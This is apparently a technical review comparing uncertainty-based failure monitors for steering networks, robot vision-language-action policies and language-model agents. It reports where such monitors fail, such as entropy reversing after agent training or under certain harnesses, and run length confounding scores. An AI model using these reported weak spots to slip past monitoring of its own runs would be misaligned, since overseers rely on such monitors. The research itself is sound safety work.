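Most of the improvement for OpenVLA and π0-FAST on LIBERO came from the outcome labels, not from temporal-difference learning. With the usual training, the same probabilities already reached 0.72 and 0.83. Temporal-difference learning clearly improved the ranking for UniVLA and the WidowX arm. It also improved the Brier score in all five settings, most on the WidowX arm, where the score fell from 0.344 to 0.192.

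With this method, entropy can therefore serve as an alarm only after someone has collected and labeled successes and failures. The researchers argue that this step is unavoidable because some uncertainty, such as uncertainty over an empty gripper, has no bearing on the outcome. The labels also have to come from a similar robot. When the researchers applied the OpenVLA predictor from LIBERO to the WidowX arm without retraining, its AUROC was 0.54.

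Another drawback of labelling whole runs is that most of a failed run may be normal. Park and colleagues train their detector so that the most suspicious moment of a failed run scores higher than the most suspicious moment of a successful one. This improved balanced accuracy by up to 11.7 percentage points over the strongest earlier trained detector. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) instead trains a detector on the part of the run just before the failure. At the same false-alarm rate, this increased early detection by up to 30% over the strongest trained alternative. Both detectors use internal features, so neither is a test of uncertainty itself.

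### Checking whether successive plans agree

Failures on a real robot can be expensive or dangerous to collect, so some monitors learn only from successful runs. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) introduces one called STAC for diffusion policies. These policies plan further ahead than they act, and STAC uses the resulting overlap between plans. If a policy plans 16 movements, carries out eight and then plans again, the last eight movements of the old plan cover the same period as the first eight of the new one. The two should roughly agree when a run is going well.

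STAC samples a batch of plans at each planning step and measures the statistical distance between the previous batch and the new one over the time steps that both cover. It compares batches rather than single plans because a policy that can pass an obstacle on either side may pick left once and right the next time, which would cause false alarms. STAC adds up the distances during the run and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a level that 95% of successful runs stay below.

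The researchers first tested STAC on two simulated mobile robots closing a box, including boxes of unfamiliar sizes. It caught 99% of failures and raised no alarm in 94% of successful runs. Monitoring the variance of the policy's output caught only 26% of failures. With the unfamiliar boxes, three monitors that looked for unusual observations raised an alarm in every run, including the 41% in which the policy succeeded. STAC raised no alarm in 93% of those successful runs, so it could distinguish new situations the policy could handle from those it could not.

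STAC did much worse when the policy made a consistent mistake, such as confidently putting an object in the wrong place. In tests where most failures were of this type, it caught 44% of failures. Agia and colleagues therefore paired it with a vision-language model that assesses from video whether the robot is making progress. The combination, called Sentinel, caught 93% but increased false alarms by 7%. The video model took 14 seconds on average to respond, which the researchers consider acceptable because a stalled robot needs less urgent attention than an erratic one.

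In a small test with a real robot pushing a chair, STAC caught eight of ten failures and Sentinel caught all ten. Each raised one false alarm in ten successful runs. Agia and colleagues aim to detect failures as they happen, not to predict them. They note that erratic movements can knock objects over or create hazards, but they score the monitor by how well it detects task failures.

STAC's performance varies widely between policies. In Gu and colleagues' comparison, it had an AUROC of 0.85 for π0-FAST on unseen LIBERO tasks but only 0.48 for π0. They gave it ten samples per step, whereas the original version used 256. The smaller number of samples may not fully explain the low score, because a simplified version that compares one plan with the next reached 0.69 for π0. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) uses this simpler approach. It checks the overlap between plans the robot has already generated and adds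 a test for unusual internal features, so it needs neither extra samples nor examples of failure.

### Requiring two warning signs

Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, describe a monitor, FIPER, that raises an alarm only if both the robot's observations are unfamiliar and its planned actions are uncertain.

FIPER measures how unfamiliar an observation is by using a network with fixed random weights and training a second network to reproduce its outputs on observations from successful runs. The second network's error is small on familiar observations and large on new ones, so FIPER uses that error as the score.

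FIPER measures uncertainty by sampling a batch of action chunks, sorting the planned positions at each future moment into bins, and adding up the entropies across moments. Suppose that at one moment, half of the sampled plans cluster to the left of an obstacle and half to the right. The variance is large, but the plans fill only two bins, so the entropy is 1 bit. If the plans are spread evenly over 16 bins from left to right, the variance is smaller but the entropy is 4 bits. Entropy doesn't depend on the distance between bins, which is a weakness for a steering network but helps here, because it distinguishes a robot with two clear options from one with no clear plan.

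The researchers tested FIPER on three simulated and two real tasks. They calibrated it on 50 successful runs for each simulated task and ten for each real one. The table gives averages over the five tasks. Detection time is the fraction of a run that passes before the monitor catches a failure.

| Monitor | Balanced accuracy | Detection time |
|---|---|---|
| FIPER | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Action entropy alone | 0.74 | 0.25 |
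| Unfamiliar observations alone | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| STAC | 0.68 | 0.42 |

FIPER caught 92% of failures but also raised an alarm in 35% of successful runs. A stricter threshold reduced false alarms to 16% of successful runs but caught 72% of failures. Römer, Kobras and colleagues chose each monitor's window length and threshold type based on its results on these same five tasks, so all these figures may be somewhat optimistic.

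The FIPER experiments also show a weakness in STAC's running total, which is higher for failed runs partly because they last longer. Adding up scores over the whole run sometimes raised accuracy, but the alarms came much later. FIPER therefore adds up only recent scores.

FIPER's tests used single-task policies, not VLAs. Its action entropy has since done well on a VLA, in experiments that compared it with a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

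### Disagreement between versions of a policy

Ten actions sampled from one policy show how varied its behaviour is, but not whether a slightly different policy would have learned to do something else. Deep ensembles, which worked well for lane-keeping, test this by comparing the outputs of several separately trained models. But training and keeping several versions of a large vision-language-action model (VLA) takes a lot of compute and storage.

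Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, imitate an ensemble by making small random changes to the weights of a trained VLA. They create four altered copies, then give the copies and the original the same observation and starting noise. Any differences among the planned actions must then come from the altered weights, and the variance of those actions is the uncertainty score. The robot carries out only the original's plan.

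They tested π0.5, a successor to π0, on LIBERO-PRO, which alters the LIBERO tasks by moving objects or changing their appearance or surroundings. They did 500 runs for each of 12 sets of changes. The altered copies had an average AUROC of 0.866, compared with 0.843 for FIPER's action entropy, 0.814 for the variance of sampled actions and 0.736 for unfamiliar observations.

The altered copies beat the variance of sampled actions in all 12 sets. Their lead over action entropy is less secure, because action entropy did better in six sets. Scores varied greatly between sets, from 0.640 to 0.961. Some scores rest on little evidence. In one set, the policy succeeded 97.8% of the time and failed only 11 times.

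These figures are not comparable with those of Gu and colleagues, who cut all runs of a LIBERO task to the same length so that longer runs had no advantage. Lee and Har use the highest score reached at any point in a run and do not mention cutting runs to equal length.

Lee and Har used labelled failures to decide how strongly to alter the weights, although they call their method training-free. In their tuning runs on a real arm, the AUROC fell from 0.75 at the best strength to 0.40 at three times that strength.

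Römer, Seeliger and colleagues use a true ensemble, but a small one, and compare its members while they are still generating an action. At each step from noise to action, every member computes a velocity, and the score adds up the squared differences between those velocities. They prove that, under certain conditions, a weighted version of this sum gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

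KL(p₁ ‖ p₂) = ∫₀¹ s/(1−s) · E‖u₁ − u₂‖² ds

Here u₁ and u₂ are the two members' velocities, E is an average over partly formed actions, and s runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the finished action). The weight s/(1−s) makes disagreements count more as s approaches 1. Averaged over all pairs of members, the divergence gives an approximate upper limit on mutual information, the epistemic part of the uncertainty. A flow-matching policy can therefore have an ensemble score much like the one for steering bins, without computing probabilities. In simulated and real-world tests, the score's failure-detection accuracy was 8 percentage points higher than that of existing methods.

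Some of a flow-matching model's uncertainty may also be measurable without a second model. *Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty* (2026) measures whether nearby partly formed actions converge or spread apart as the model refines them. Stronger convergence indicates lower uncertainty. The score applies only to the action the robot is generating, so it could show low uncertainty once the robot has settled on going left, even if going right was equally likely at the start.

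More elaborate measures do not always predict failures better than simple ones. Lee and Har trained π0.5 to put a green cup in a box with a real arm, then tested it with a black cup in 50 runs, 20 of which failed. The simple check for unfamiliar observations had an AUROC of 0.948, compared with 0.862 for the altered copies, 0.803 for sampled variance and 0.716 for action entropy. The simple check may have done best because almost anything unfamiliar is a sign of trouble in a single, tightly controlled task. Lee and Har counted a run as a failure if the robot ran out of time or if they stopped it early for safety, so the results do not show whether any of the scores predicted the safety stops in particular.

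## Does uncertainty warn of failures in language-model agents?

Uncertainty can warn of failures, but no uncertainty score has worked reliably across agents and tasks. In small cooperative games, a monitor trained on entropy and related statistics prevented some failures. On customer-service tasks, scores based on token probabilities do little better than guessing on average, and some give failed runs higher confidence than successful ones. Comparing several complete runs of a task often works better, but it multiplies the computation and helps little while a single run is under way. Many of the scores that predict failure also overlap with run length, a simpler signal.

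### A monitor that restarts the game

Barbi and colleagues ran the most direct test of the idea. Their monitor, which restarts the game or deletes the latest messages when failure looks likely, uses three statistics based on surprisal, −log₂ p, which is large for an unlikely option. Entropy, H, is the average surprisal. Varentropy, V, is the variance of the surprisal, and kurtosis, K, measures how much of that variance comes from rare, extreme values:

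V = Σ pᵢ (−log₂ pᵢ − H)²

K = Σ pᵢ (−log₂ pᵢ − H)⁴ / V²

For the robot whose four actions have probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, entropy is 1.36 bits, varentropy is about 1.66 and kurtosis is about 1.76. Varentropy is zero when one option has a probability of 1, and also when all options are equally likely, because every option is then equally surprising. It is high when one option is the most likely but the others still have noticeable probability.

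The agents played three games. In the first, only one agent has a description of the culprit, and only the other can see the ten suspects. They exchange questions and answers until the agent with the description accuses someone. In the second game, every agent can see all 20 suspects but holds different clues, and any agent can end the game by accusing someone. The third, GovSim, is a fishing simulation in which the agents share a stock of fish that doubles after each round, up to its original size. They succeed if the stock lasts 12 rounds.

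With one restart allowed, the monitor raised the success rate in the two-agent detective game by 6.1 percentage points for GPT-4o, 10.6 for Llama-3.1-70B and 10.3 for Qwen-2.5-72B. In the group game, the gains were 4.1, 7.0 and 4.5 points. The largest gain was 17.4 points, for Llama in a harder two-agent game with 14 suspects and two restarts.

Restarting a game might help regardless of what triggers the restart, so the researchers also tested a monitor that restarted games at random. In the two-agent game with Qwen, random restarts raised the success rate from 59.8% to 62.5%, while the uncertainty monitor raised it to 70.1%, so the timing of the restart clearly mattered. Timing mattered less in the group game, where Qwen averaged 61.5% without restarts, 64.2% with random restarts and 66.1% with the uncertainty monitor, so more than half of the monitor's gain came from trying again.

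The fishing result is weaker. Qwen-1.5-110B kept the fish stock alive in 11 of 20 games (55%) with the monitor and 7 of 20 (35%) without it, and the 95% intervals extend about 20 percentage points either way. GPT-4o succeeded in every game even without the monitor.

Barbi and colleagues also examined 50 of the alarms from Llama's two-agent games. In 48% of them, an agent had shared false information. Another 28% involved an agent that kept asking about the same suspect, lost track of its role or forgot something it had been told. The researchers found no clear problem in the remaining 24%.

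The most useful statistics varied by model. The researchers used separate validation games to pick the best combination of statistics for each model and role. For the accusing agent, they chose entropy for GPT-4o, varentropy for Qwen, and varentropy with kurtosis for Llama.

### Combining the turns of a run

Bouchard and Chauhan tested a wider range of scores on tasks closer to commercial use, without intervening. They ran five models, from Qwen2.5-7B to MiniMax-M3, on 200 function-calling tasks from the BFCL-v4 benchmark and on three sets of customer-service tasks from τ²-bench: 50 for an airline, 114 for a telecom company and 114 for a retailer. In τ²-bench, the agent talks to a simulated customer and can look up or change records.

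Scoring an agent's confidence from token probabilities requires choosing how to score each turn and how to combine those scores. Sequence probability multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in the agent's action, so longer actions tend to get lower scores. A length-normalised version takes the geometric mean instead. The overall score can then be, for example, the first turn's score, the average across turns or the lowest score of any turn.

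These choices can reverse the result. The table shows the AUROC for Qwen3.5-9B on the telecom tasks, where it failed 23 of 114 runs.

| Score for each turn | First turn only | Average of turns | Least confident turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.23 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Length-normalised probability | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| Confidence from token entropy | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The 95% intervals are about ±0.15 for the 0.73 and ±0.10 for the length-normalised first-turn score, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain the whole gap, although this is the most striking case among many. The 0.73 is also weak evidence about confidence, because correcting for the length of the actions reduces it to 0.34. It probably reflects how much the agent wrote.

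Across the 15 combinations of model and τ²-bench domain, the best fixed choice of score and combining rule had an average AUROC of 0.53. Choosing the best score and rule for each model and domain after seeing the results raised the average to 0.62. Averaging length-normalised probability over turns, which Oh and colleagues also tried in their survey, was at or below chance for every model on the airline tasks. Token entropy did better on BFCL-v4, with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.71 for three of the models.

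Of the 240 AUROCs for token-probability scores in the main comparison, 91 were below 0.5. Most of these could be noise, but 21 had 95% intervals entirely below 0.5. In those cases, a monitor that stopped the least confident runs would have been more likely to stop a successful run than a failed one.

The next table compares the types of score, using the best score of each type for each model and dataset. It shows the average and the highest AUROC of these best scores.

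| Type of score | Extra computation | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | None | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Model's assessment of its own run | One more pass | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| Agreement between actions | Three more runs | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Agreement between final messages | Three more runs | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Agreement between outcomes, judged by another model | Three more runs | 0.69 | 0.87 |

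Choosing the best score of each type after seeing the results favours types with more candidate scores. Token probabilities had by far the most candidates and still came second to last.

Self-assessment, measured by the probability that a model gave to "True", had an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.85 on BFCL-v4 but between 0.23 and 0.66 on the airline tasks.

Many of these comparisons rest on few runs. In eight of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, the rarer outcome occurred fewer than 20 times, and the intervals typically extended 0.17 either way. For Qwen3.5-9B on the airline tasks, agreement between outcomes scored 0.87 and the best self-assessment scored 0.43, a gap too large to be noise even with 13 failures. For the other four models, the airline results do not show whether agreement or self-assessment is better.

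### Carrying uncertainty from step to step

Averaging uncertainty across turns treats each turn separately, but a mistake in one turn can affect later ones. An agent may be uncertain when it misreads a date, then book the wrong flight with complete confidence. Several methods try to carry uncertainty from earlier turns into later estimates.

SAUP, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2025, gives each step a weight that depends on the agent's situation. It then combines the steps by root mean square:

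U = √( (1/N) Σ (Wₙ Uₙ)² )

Here N is the number of steps, Uₙ is the uncertainty at step n and Wₙ is its weight. Squaring makes a single very uncertain step count for more. With all weights equal to 1, four steps with an uncertainty of 1 give a total of 1, while one step at 4 and three at 0 give 2, although the average uncertainty is 1 in both cases.

UProp, which Duan and colleagues published the same year, separates the uncertainty in the current decision from the uncertainty inherited from earlier steps. In the flight example, the booking would have little uncertainty of its own but inherit some from the doubtful date.

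Bouchard and Chauhan tested several scores modelled on SAUP. One gave more weight to a step if the conversation had drifted from the original request or the result of an action did not match the action. The best of these scores averaged 0.43 across the τ²-bench tasks, below chance and below the 0.53 of the best simple rule. A version with equal weights also scored 0.43, so the weights made almost no difference. Changing the weights may not help much when the underlying step scores are misleading.

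Bouchard and Chauhan did not test SAUP itself, because they had neither the agent's reasoning separate from its actions, which the original method uses, nor labels describing the agent's situation at each step, which its learned version needs.

### Running the same task several times

An agent that is unsure what to do may act differently each time it attempts the same task. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) measured this variation on 200 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several passages. The agent could search for passages, read them and submit an answer. Four models attempted each question ten times, for 8,000 runs in total.

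For each model, the table shows how well the best signal predicted whether the model's most common answer was wrong. It also compares accuracy on questions where the ten runs followed at most two different action sequences with accuracy on those where they followed four or more.

| Model | Best signal | AUROC | Accuracy, at most 2 sequences | Accuracy, 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Number of action sequences | 0.78 | 86.5% | 41.2% |
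| Llama 3.1 70B | Spread of final answers | 0.71 | 82.3% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5 | Spread of final answers | 0.69 | 85.9% | 53.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Spread of final answers | 0.62 | 86.4% | 60.3% |

Question difficulty explains some of this relationship, since hard questions lead to more varied behaviour and more errors. After controlling for difficulty, the correlation between the number of sequences and accuracy was −0.49 for Gemini but only −0.16 for GPT-5 and Llama, and it disappeared for Claude. Mehta attributes Claude's result to a lack of variation, because Claude was both consistent and correct on 68% of the questions.

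In this study, asking the models for their confidence worked much worse than comparing runs. On 100 questions, the AUROC was 0.48 to 0.55 for stated confidence and 0.65 to 0.74 for consistency across runs. Self-assessment did better in Bouchard and Chauhan's tests, perhaps because they gave the model the full transcript and the company's policy, so it had rules to check the run against.

A monitor has to warn before a run ends, and the evidence that uncertainty can predict failure that early is weaker. Mehta found that agreement on actions at the second step predicted a correct answer with an AUROC of only 0.49 to 0.60. Bouchard and Chauhan tried a similar check on GPT-4o-mini's airline runs. At each of 647 decision points, they sampled five more candidates for the next action without carrying them out. The best resulting score was 0.59, and the test included only 12 successful runs. Much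 of the useful disagreement may appear only as the runs progress.

Mehta's agents only searched and read, so repeating a task ten times did no harm, but an agent that issues refunds could repeat a task safely only in a copy of its environment. The method also depends on randomness in the model's output. In a smaller test with that randomness turned off, Claude and Gemini followed the same sequence of actions every time, whether or not they were right.

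Agreement can also mean that the agent keeps failing in the same way. In the τ²-bench tests, the judging model considered two successful runs equivalent 95% of the time, two failed runs 40% of the time, and a success and a failure 22% of the time. Qwen2.5-7B failed all four attempts at 31 of the 50 airline tasks, and agreement on which actions to use had an AUROC of 0.22 for this model.

An agent can make the same error in every run, which limits how much accuracy improves when a monitor lets it act only if its runs agree. In Mehta's study, answering only when three runs agreed raised accuracy to 87–88% for three of the models, but they then answered only 54–62% of the questions. Gemini's accuracy rose only from 72.2% to 73.4%. About 61% of Claude's errors were on questions where it behaved consistently, compared with 25% of Llama's. *GraphACM* (2026), which proposes another way to compare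 an agent's runs, warns against using consistency alone to authorise actions with serious consequences.

### When the signal reverses

The program around a language model, often called a harness, controls which tools the model can use, what goes into its prompt and when a run stops. In *AlphaDiana*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) found that changing the harness can change what entropy indicates. They tested Gemma-4-31B on the same questions, which combined text and images, with three different harnesses and with none.

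| Set-up | Entropy of wrong runs compared with correct runs |
|---|---|
| Model alone | Lower, especially in long runs |
| OpenCode | Lower, especially in long runs |
| OpenClaw | Largely the same |
| ZeroClaw | Higher on average |

An alarm for high entropy might therefore catch some failures under ZeroClaw but would miss the long, confident failures under OpenCode. Zhou and colleagues plot these differences but don't give AUROCs, so it is hard to tell how strong the differences are.

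These results do not establish the cause, but tool use may be part of it. ZeroClaw rarely used tools in this test. In runs on mathematics and science questions, entropy often fell after a tool returned a result, whether the final answer was right or wrong, perhaps because a tool's output makes the next few words easier to predict. An agent that copies a number from a calculator can be certain of the number even if it ran the wrong calculation.

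Repetition is another possible explanation, since repeated text is easy to predict. But on one of the other benchmarks, a model used to label errors flagged repetition in similar shares of the wrong runs under OpenCode (37%) and ZeroClaw (39%), so repetition alone may not explain the difference between them.

Further training can also reverse the signal. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a Qwen2.5-7B agent to state, with each action, how likely it was to complete the task, and rewarded confidence that matched the outcome. Before training, token entropy predicted the outcome better than the agent's stated confidence did in all three test environments. Training cut average entropy to about a sixth, and entropy's AUROC fell to 0.40 in the text adventure TextWorld and 0.43 in the simulated shop WebShop. The model had become most certain at steps in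 failing runs. A developer would therefore need to retest an agent's entropy monitor after updating the agent.

### Failing runs are often longer

Run length can inflate evaluation scores for agents, as it does for robot arms. Suppose that successful runs take 10 steps and failed runs continue until a limit of 50. If a researcher labels every step by the outcome of its run and uses the step number as the warning score, the AUROC is 0.90, because four-fifths of the steps in failed runs come after every successful run has ended. But the step number can't distinguish failing runs from successful ones during the first 10 steps, when a warning would be most useful.

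Hathidara found that this effect was large in practice. The table gives AUROCs for predicting a run's outcome from a single step. The third environment, ALFWorld, consists of household tasks described in text.

| Environment | Step number and output length only | Stated confidence before training | Stated confidence after training | After training, with step number and length removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
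| ALFWorld | 0.787 | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.626 |
| TextWorld | 0.855 | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.677 |
| WebShop | 0.799 | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.811 |

In ALFWorld and TextWorld, step number and output length alone predicted failure better than the trained confidence did. The trained confidence still contained some information that those two measures lacked, most clearly in WebShop.

The number of turns also predicted failure in many of Bouchard and Chauhan's tests. On the airline tasks, turn count gave AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.78, while the best token-probability score for each model reached 0.56 to 0.62. For Qwen3.5-9B on the telecom tasks, turn count scored 0.81, compared with 0.73 for averaged sequence probability. Across all 15 combinations of model and task type in τ²-bench, turn count averaged about 0.66, higher than the average from picking the best token-probability score for each combination in hindsight.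 However, it was close to guessing for MiniMax-M3 on the telecom and retail tasks. Bouchard and Chauhan did not combine turn count with uncertainty, so it is unclear whether adding uncertainty would have improved the predictions.

The same problem may affect the other studies. In Mehta's runs, questions that took more steps also produced more distinct action sequences, with correlations of 0.50 to 0.74. Barbi and colleagues always gave their monitor the turn number, and found that early alarms often came in games that later succeeded, while late alarms more often came in games that failed. They did not compare it with a monitor that used only the turn number, so the turn number may account for some of its success.

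A long run can be a sign of trouble, and a step limit already uses this. An uncertainty monitor is worth its extra computation only if it predicts failure better than the step count or warns earlier. One way to test this is with only the first few steps of each run. In the first three steps of live ALFWorld runs, the step number scored 0.50. The untrained agent's stated confidence scored 0.69, and four versions of the training raised it to between 0.74 and 0.79.

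Even this early signal may show only that some tasks are harder than others, so Hathidara also compared successful and failed attempts at the same task. In ALFWorld, the early AUROC for this comparison was 0.61 before training and 0.59 to 0.66 afterwards, with no detectable improvement in any version. Training had made the signal better at identifying tasks the agent would probably fail, which could help an operator decide which tasks to give to a person from the start, but not detectably better at identifying when a particular attempt was going wrong. In TextWorld, training raised the AUROC for attempts at the same task by 0.07 over the first three steps, with a 95% interval of 0.01 to 0.13.

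## Why does the same measure inform in one domain and not in another?

Lane-keeping suits an uncertainty monitor unusually well because there is normally one right steering angle, a bad choice soon becomes apparent, and the monitor needs to predict only a few seconds ahead. Conditions are less favourable for robot arms and language-model agents. But some of the apparent difference between domains comes from differences between the measures, as the main results show.

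| Signal | System | Label predicted | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information, 128 dropout passes | Steering network, simulator | Angle that a person marked unsafe | AUROC 0.77 | Michelmore and colleagues |
| Disagreement among 50 models | Steering network, simulator | Car leaves the track 1–3 seconds later | F3 94 | Grewal and colleagues |
| Average token entropy | OpenVLA robot policy, LIBERO | Task unfinished when time runs out | AUROC 0.50 | *SAFE* |
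| Variance of ten sampled actions | OpenVLA, LIBERO | Task unfinished when time runs out | AUROC 0.65 | *SAFE* |
| Predictor trained on action probabilities | OpenVLA, LIBERO | Task unfinished when time runs out | AUROC 0.73 | Francis-Meretzki and colleagues |
| Average token entropy | GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5, customer service | Failed task | AUROC 0.47–0.66 | Oh and colleagues |
| Sequence probability of the last turn | Five language models, customer service | Failed task | AUROC 0.53 on average | Bouchard and Chauhan |
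| Entropy statistics and turn number, trained classifier | Llama-3.1-70B, two-agent detective game | Lost game | Success rate up 10.6 points | Barbi and colleagues |

These scores cannot be ranked against one another. For example, a monitor that has no information can still have a high F3 score. If half the test cases are failures, an alarm that is always on has a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F3 of 91, but its AUROC is 0.5. The ensemble's precision was 96%, so its F3 of 94 did not arise this way, but that score cannot be converted into an AUROC.

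The failure labels and warning times also differ between domains. A car that leaves the track is in danger, but a robot that runs out of time may have done no harm. Bouchard and Chauhan computed their agent scores after each run had ended, so their figures measure how well a score sorts finished runs but not how early it could give a warning.

The failure rate affects how far to trust an AUROC. The 0.66 in the table comes from Kimi-K2.5 on telecom tasks, where the agent succeeded 96.5% of the time, failing only four of 114 tasks. On the retail tasks, where the same model failed more than half the time, the AUROC was 0.47.

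Most importantly, the driving successes rest mainly on disagreement among models or dropout passes, while the weakest robot and agent results come from the entropy of a single model. When a planner's own entropy controlled a simulated car in traffic, the car successfully completed a smaller share of its routes. On a robot arm, disagreement among slightly altered copies of a policy reached an average AUROC of 0.87, although on a different policy and with a test that may have favoured long runs. Comparing the same measure in both domains would therefore narrow the gap between cars and robots. Whether the same is true for agents is harder to say, because repeated runs of one language model measure how much its behaviour varies, not whether separately trained models disagree.

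No published study appears to have tested one measure under one protocol on cars, robots and agents. *From Sequence to Structure* (2026) comes closest. It tests predictive entropy and several other scores on six models and three benchmarks, but all three benchmarks are for language-model agents. *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025) adapts four token-based measures from language models to robot policies, but tests them only on robots. The explanations below therefore draw on separate experiments and, in places, on arithmetic alone.

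### Several actions may be equally good

Suppose a car can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, and its planner gives each option a probability of 0.5. The entropy is 1 bit, but both paths may be safe as long as the car commits to one. A second car's planner fails to detect the obstacle and assigns a probability of 0.98 to driving straight ahead and 0.02 to a single alternative, so its entropy is about 0.14 bits. A monitor that stops a car when entropy exceeds a threshold between those two values would stop the first car but let the second hit the obstacle.

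Mutual information avoids the false alarm if all ensemble members rate both sides equally, but it does not help with the second car if they all miss the obstacle.

An ensemble of networks that each output one angle can also agree on a dangerous one. Grewal and colleagues trained their networks to minimise the squared error from a human driver's steering. If half the drivers in the training data steered 10 degrees left around an obstacle and half steered 10 degrees right, the angle with the smallest average squared error would be zero, straight at the obstacle. Well-trained networks would all learn roughly that angle, so their disagreement would be low. This follows from the training objective; the researchers did not observe it. On an empty track it would rarely matter, because drivers have little reason to choose opposite directions.

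Agents often have several good options. A booking agent can ask for a customer's travel dates first or look up the account first, and either may lead to the right result. Oh and colleagues call this intrinsic solution multiplicity. They list it as an open problem because high uncertainty at a step can mean either that the agent lacks knowledge or that it has several valid actions.

In *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning*, Kang, Diao and colleagues (2026) kept an agent's reasoning before a tool call fixed and had the model write the call 16 times. A language-model judge sorted the calls by intent into 2.9 to 3.4 groups on average, depending on the tool, so one line of reasoning can lead to several different actions. The experiment does not show that those actions are equally good, because the reasoning came from failed runs and the researchers' training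 method relies on some of the new calls succeeding where the original failed. The effect of multiplicity on the agents' poor scores therefore remains an inference.

### Some uncertain choices do not affect the outcome

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues use a two-step task to show that even a perfect copy of an expert can have misleading uncertainty. At each step, the policy chooses between actions A and B. Choosing B at the first step earns one point, and no other choice earns anything. A run succeeds if it earns that point.

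The expert always chooses B first and then picks at random. A policy whose probabilities match the expert's behaviour exactly has an entropy of 0 bits at the first step and 1 bit at the second, and it succeeds every time. Its uncertainty at the second step is therefore unrelated to whether it succeeds.

A second policy, added here for comparison, chooses B 90% of the time at the first step and always chooses A at the second.

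| Policy | Entropy, step 1 | Entropy, step 2 | Average | Highest | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the expert | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Less reliable at step 1 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 90% |

The worse policy looks more certain because both its average entropy and its highest entropy are lower. To rank the policies correctly, a monitor would need information that the first step mattered and the second did not.

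In the researchers' real-world example, a robot is unsure whether to open or close its empty gripper. Once the gripper is holding a cup, the same uncertainty could mean that the robot is about to drop it.

The gripper case is an illustration rather than a measured result, and the results in *SAFE* suggest that gripper uncertainty is useful overall. When the robot sampled ten actions, the variance of the gripper command alone had an average AUROC of 0.71 on unseen tasks, the same as the variance of the whole action. The variance of changes in the hand's position scored 0.62, and that of changes in its rotation scored 0.64. The gripper command did better than both in three of the four settings. The published scores don't separate moments when the gripper was empty from those when it held something, so we can't tell from them how much noise the idle moments added.

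Francis-Meretzki and colleagues trained a predictor on outcomes, and it outperformed average entropy. This result is indirect experimental evidence for the broader point, because the predictor could have done better by learning to ignore irrelevant choices. It could also have done better by learning which patterns over time precede a failure, and the experiment did not separate the two explanations.

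### One action can be written in many ways

A language model can express the same action in different words or code. Suppose an agent writes a restaurant booking ten times. Four versions put the party size before the time, three put the time first, and three use a different style of quotation mark. If a monitor treats these as three outcomes, their probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the entropy is 1.57 bits. But all ten versions make the same booking, so the agent isn't uncertain about the action.

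Semantic entropy deals with this by grouping outputs by meaning before computing the entropy. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced the idea in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), and Farquhar and colleagues refined it in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) describes one version:

1. Sample several answers to the same question, with randomness turned on.
2. For each pair of answers, use a model trained to judge implication to estimate whether the first implies the second and the second implies the first.
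3. Put the two answers in the same group if both probabilities are above 0.5.
4. Divide the size of each group by the number of answers to get the group's probability.
5. Compute the entropy of those probabilities.

The ten bookings would form one group and have a semantic entropy of zero. If five were for 7 pm and five for 8 pm, they would form two groups and have an entropy of 1 bit. But a model that gives the same wrong answer every time also has an entropy of zero.

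In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026) tested the method on actions. Eight language models wrote function calls for up to 1,000 requests, such as looking up a historical event with the right country and dates. The researchers got poor results from judging whether one call implied another, so they instead grouped calls with identical text, or calls with the same syntax tree, a representation of the code's structure. When comparing trees, they ignored the order of the arguments.

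| Score | Samples per request | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy without grouping | 10 | 0.68 |
| Entropy, identical text grouped | 10 | 0.72 |
| Entropy, matching syntax trees grouped | 10 | 0.74 |
| Probability of one complete call | 1 | 0.76 |
| Probability of one call, meaningful tokens only | 1 | 0.78 |

Grouping helped, which is good evidence that differences in wording had been adding noise. But the probability of a single call did at least as well with a tenth of the samples. Scoring only meaningful tokens, such as function names and argument values, gave a further gain that was not statistically significant.

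Function calls may leave less room for rewording than ordinary prose. Function calls had an average token probability of 0.97 and their samples formed 3.4 groups, compared with 0.71 and 6.4 groups for answers to general-knowledge questions. With added randomness or 30 samples, the syntax-tree method matched the single call's probability on requests the models could answer, but not on those for which no suitable function was available.

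Another way to remove the effect of wording is to compute entropy over a fixed list of actions. *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* (2026) does this for an agent that can call one of 16 tools or reply to the user, so the maximum entropy is about 4.1 bits, however many ways there are to phrase a reply. But a list of tool names leaves out the arguments, so a refund to the right customer and a refund to the wrong one count as the same action.

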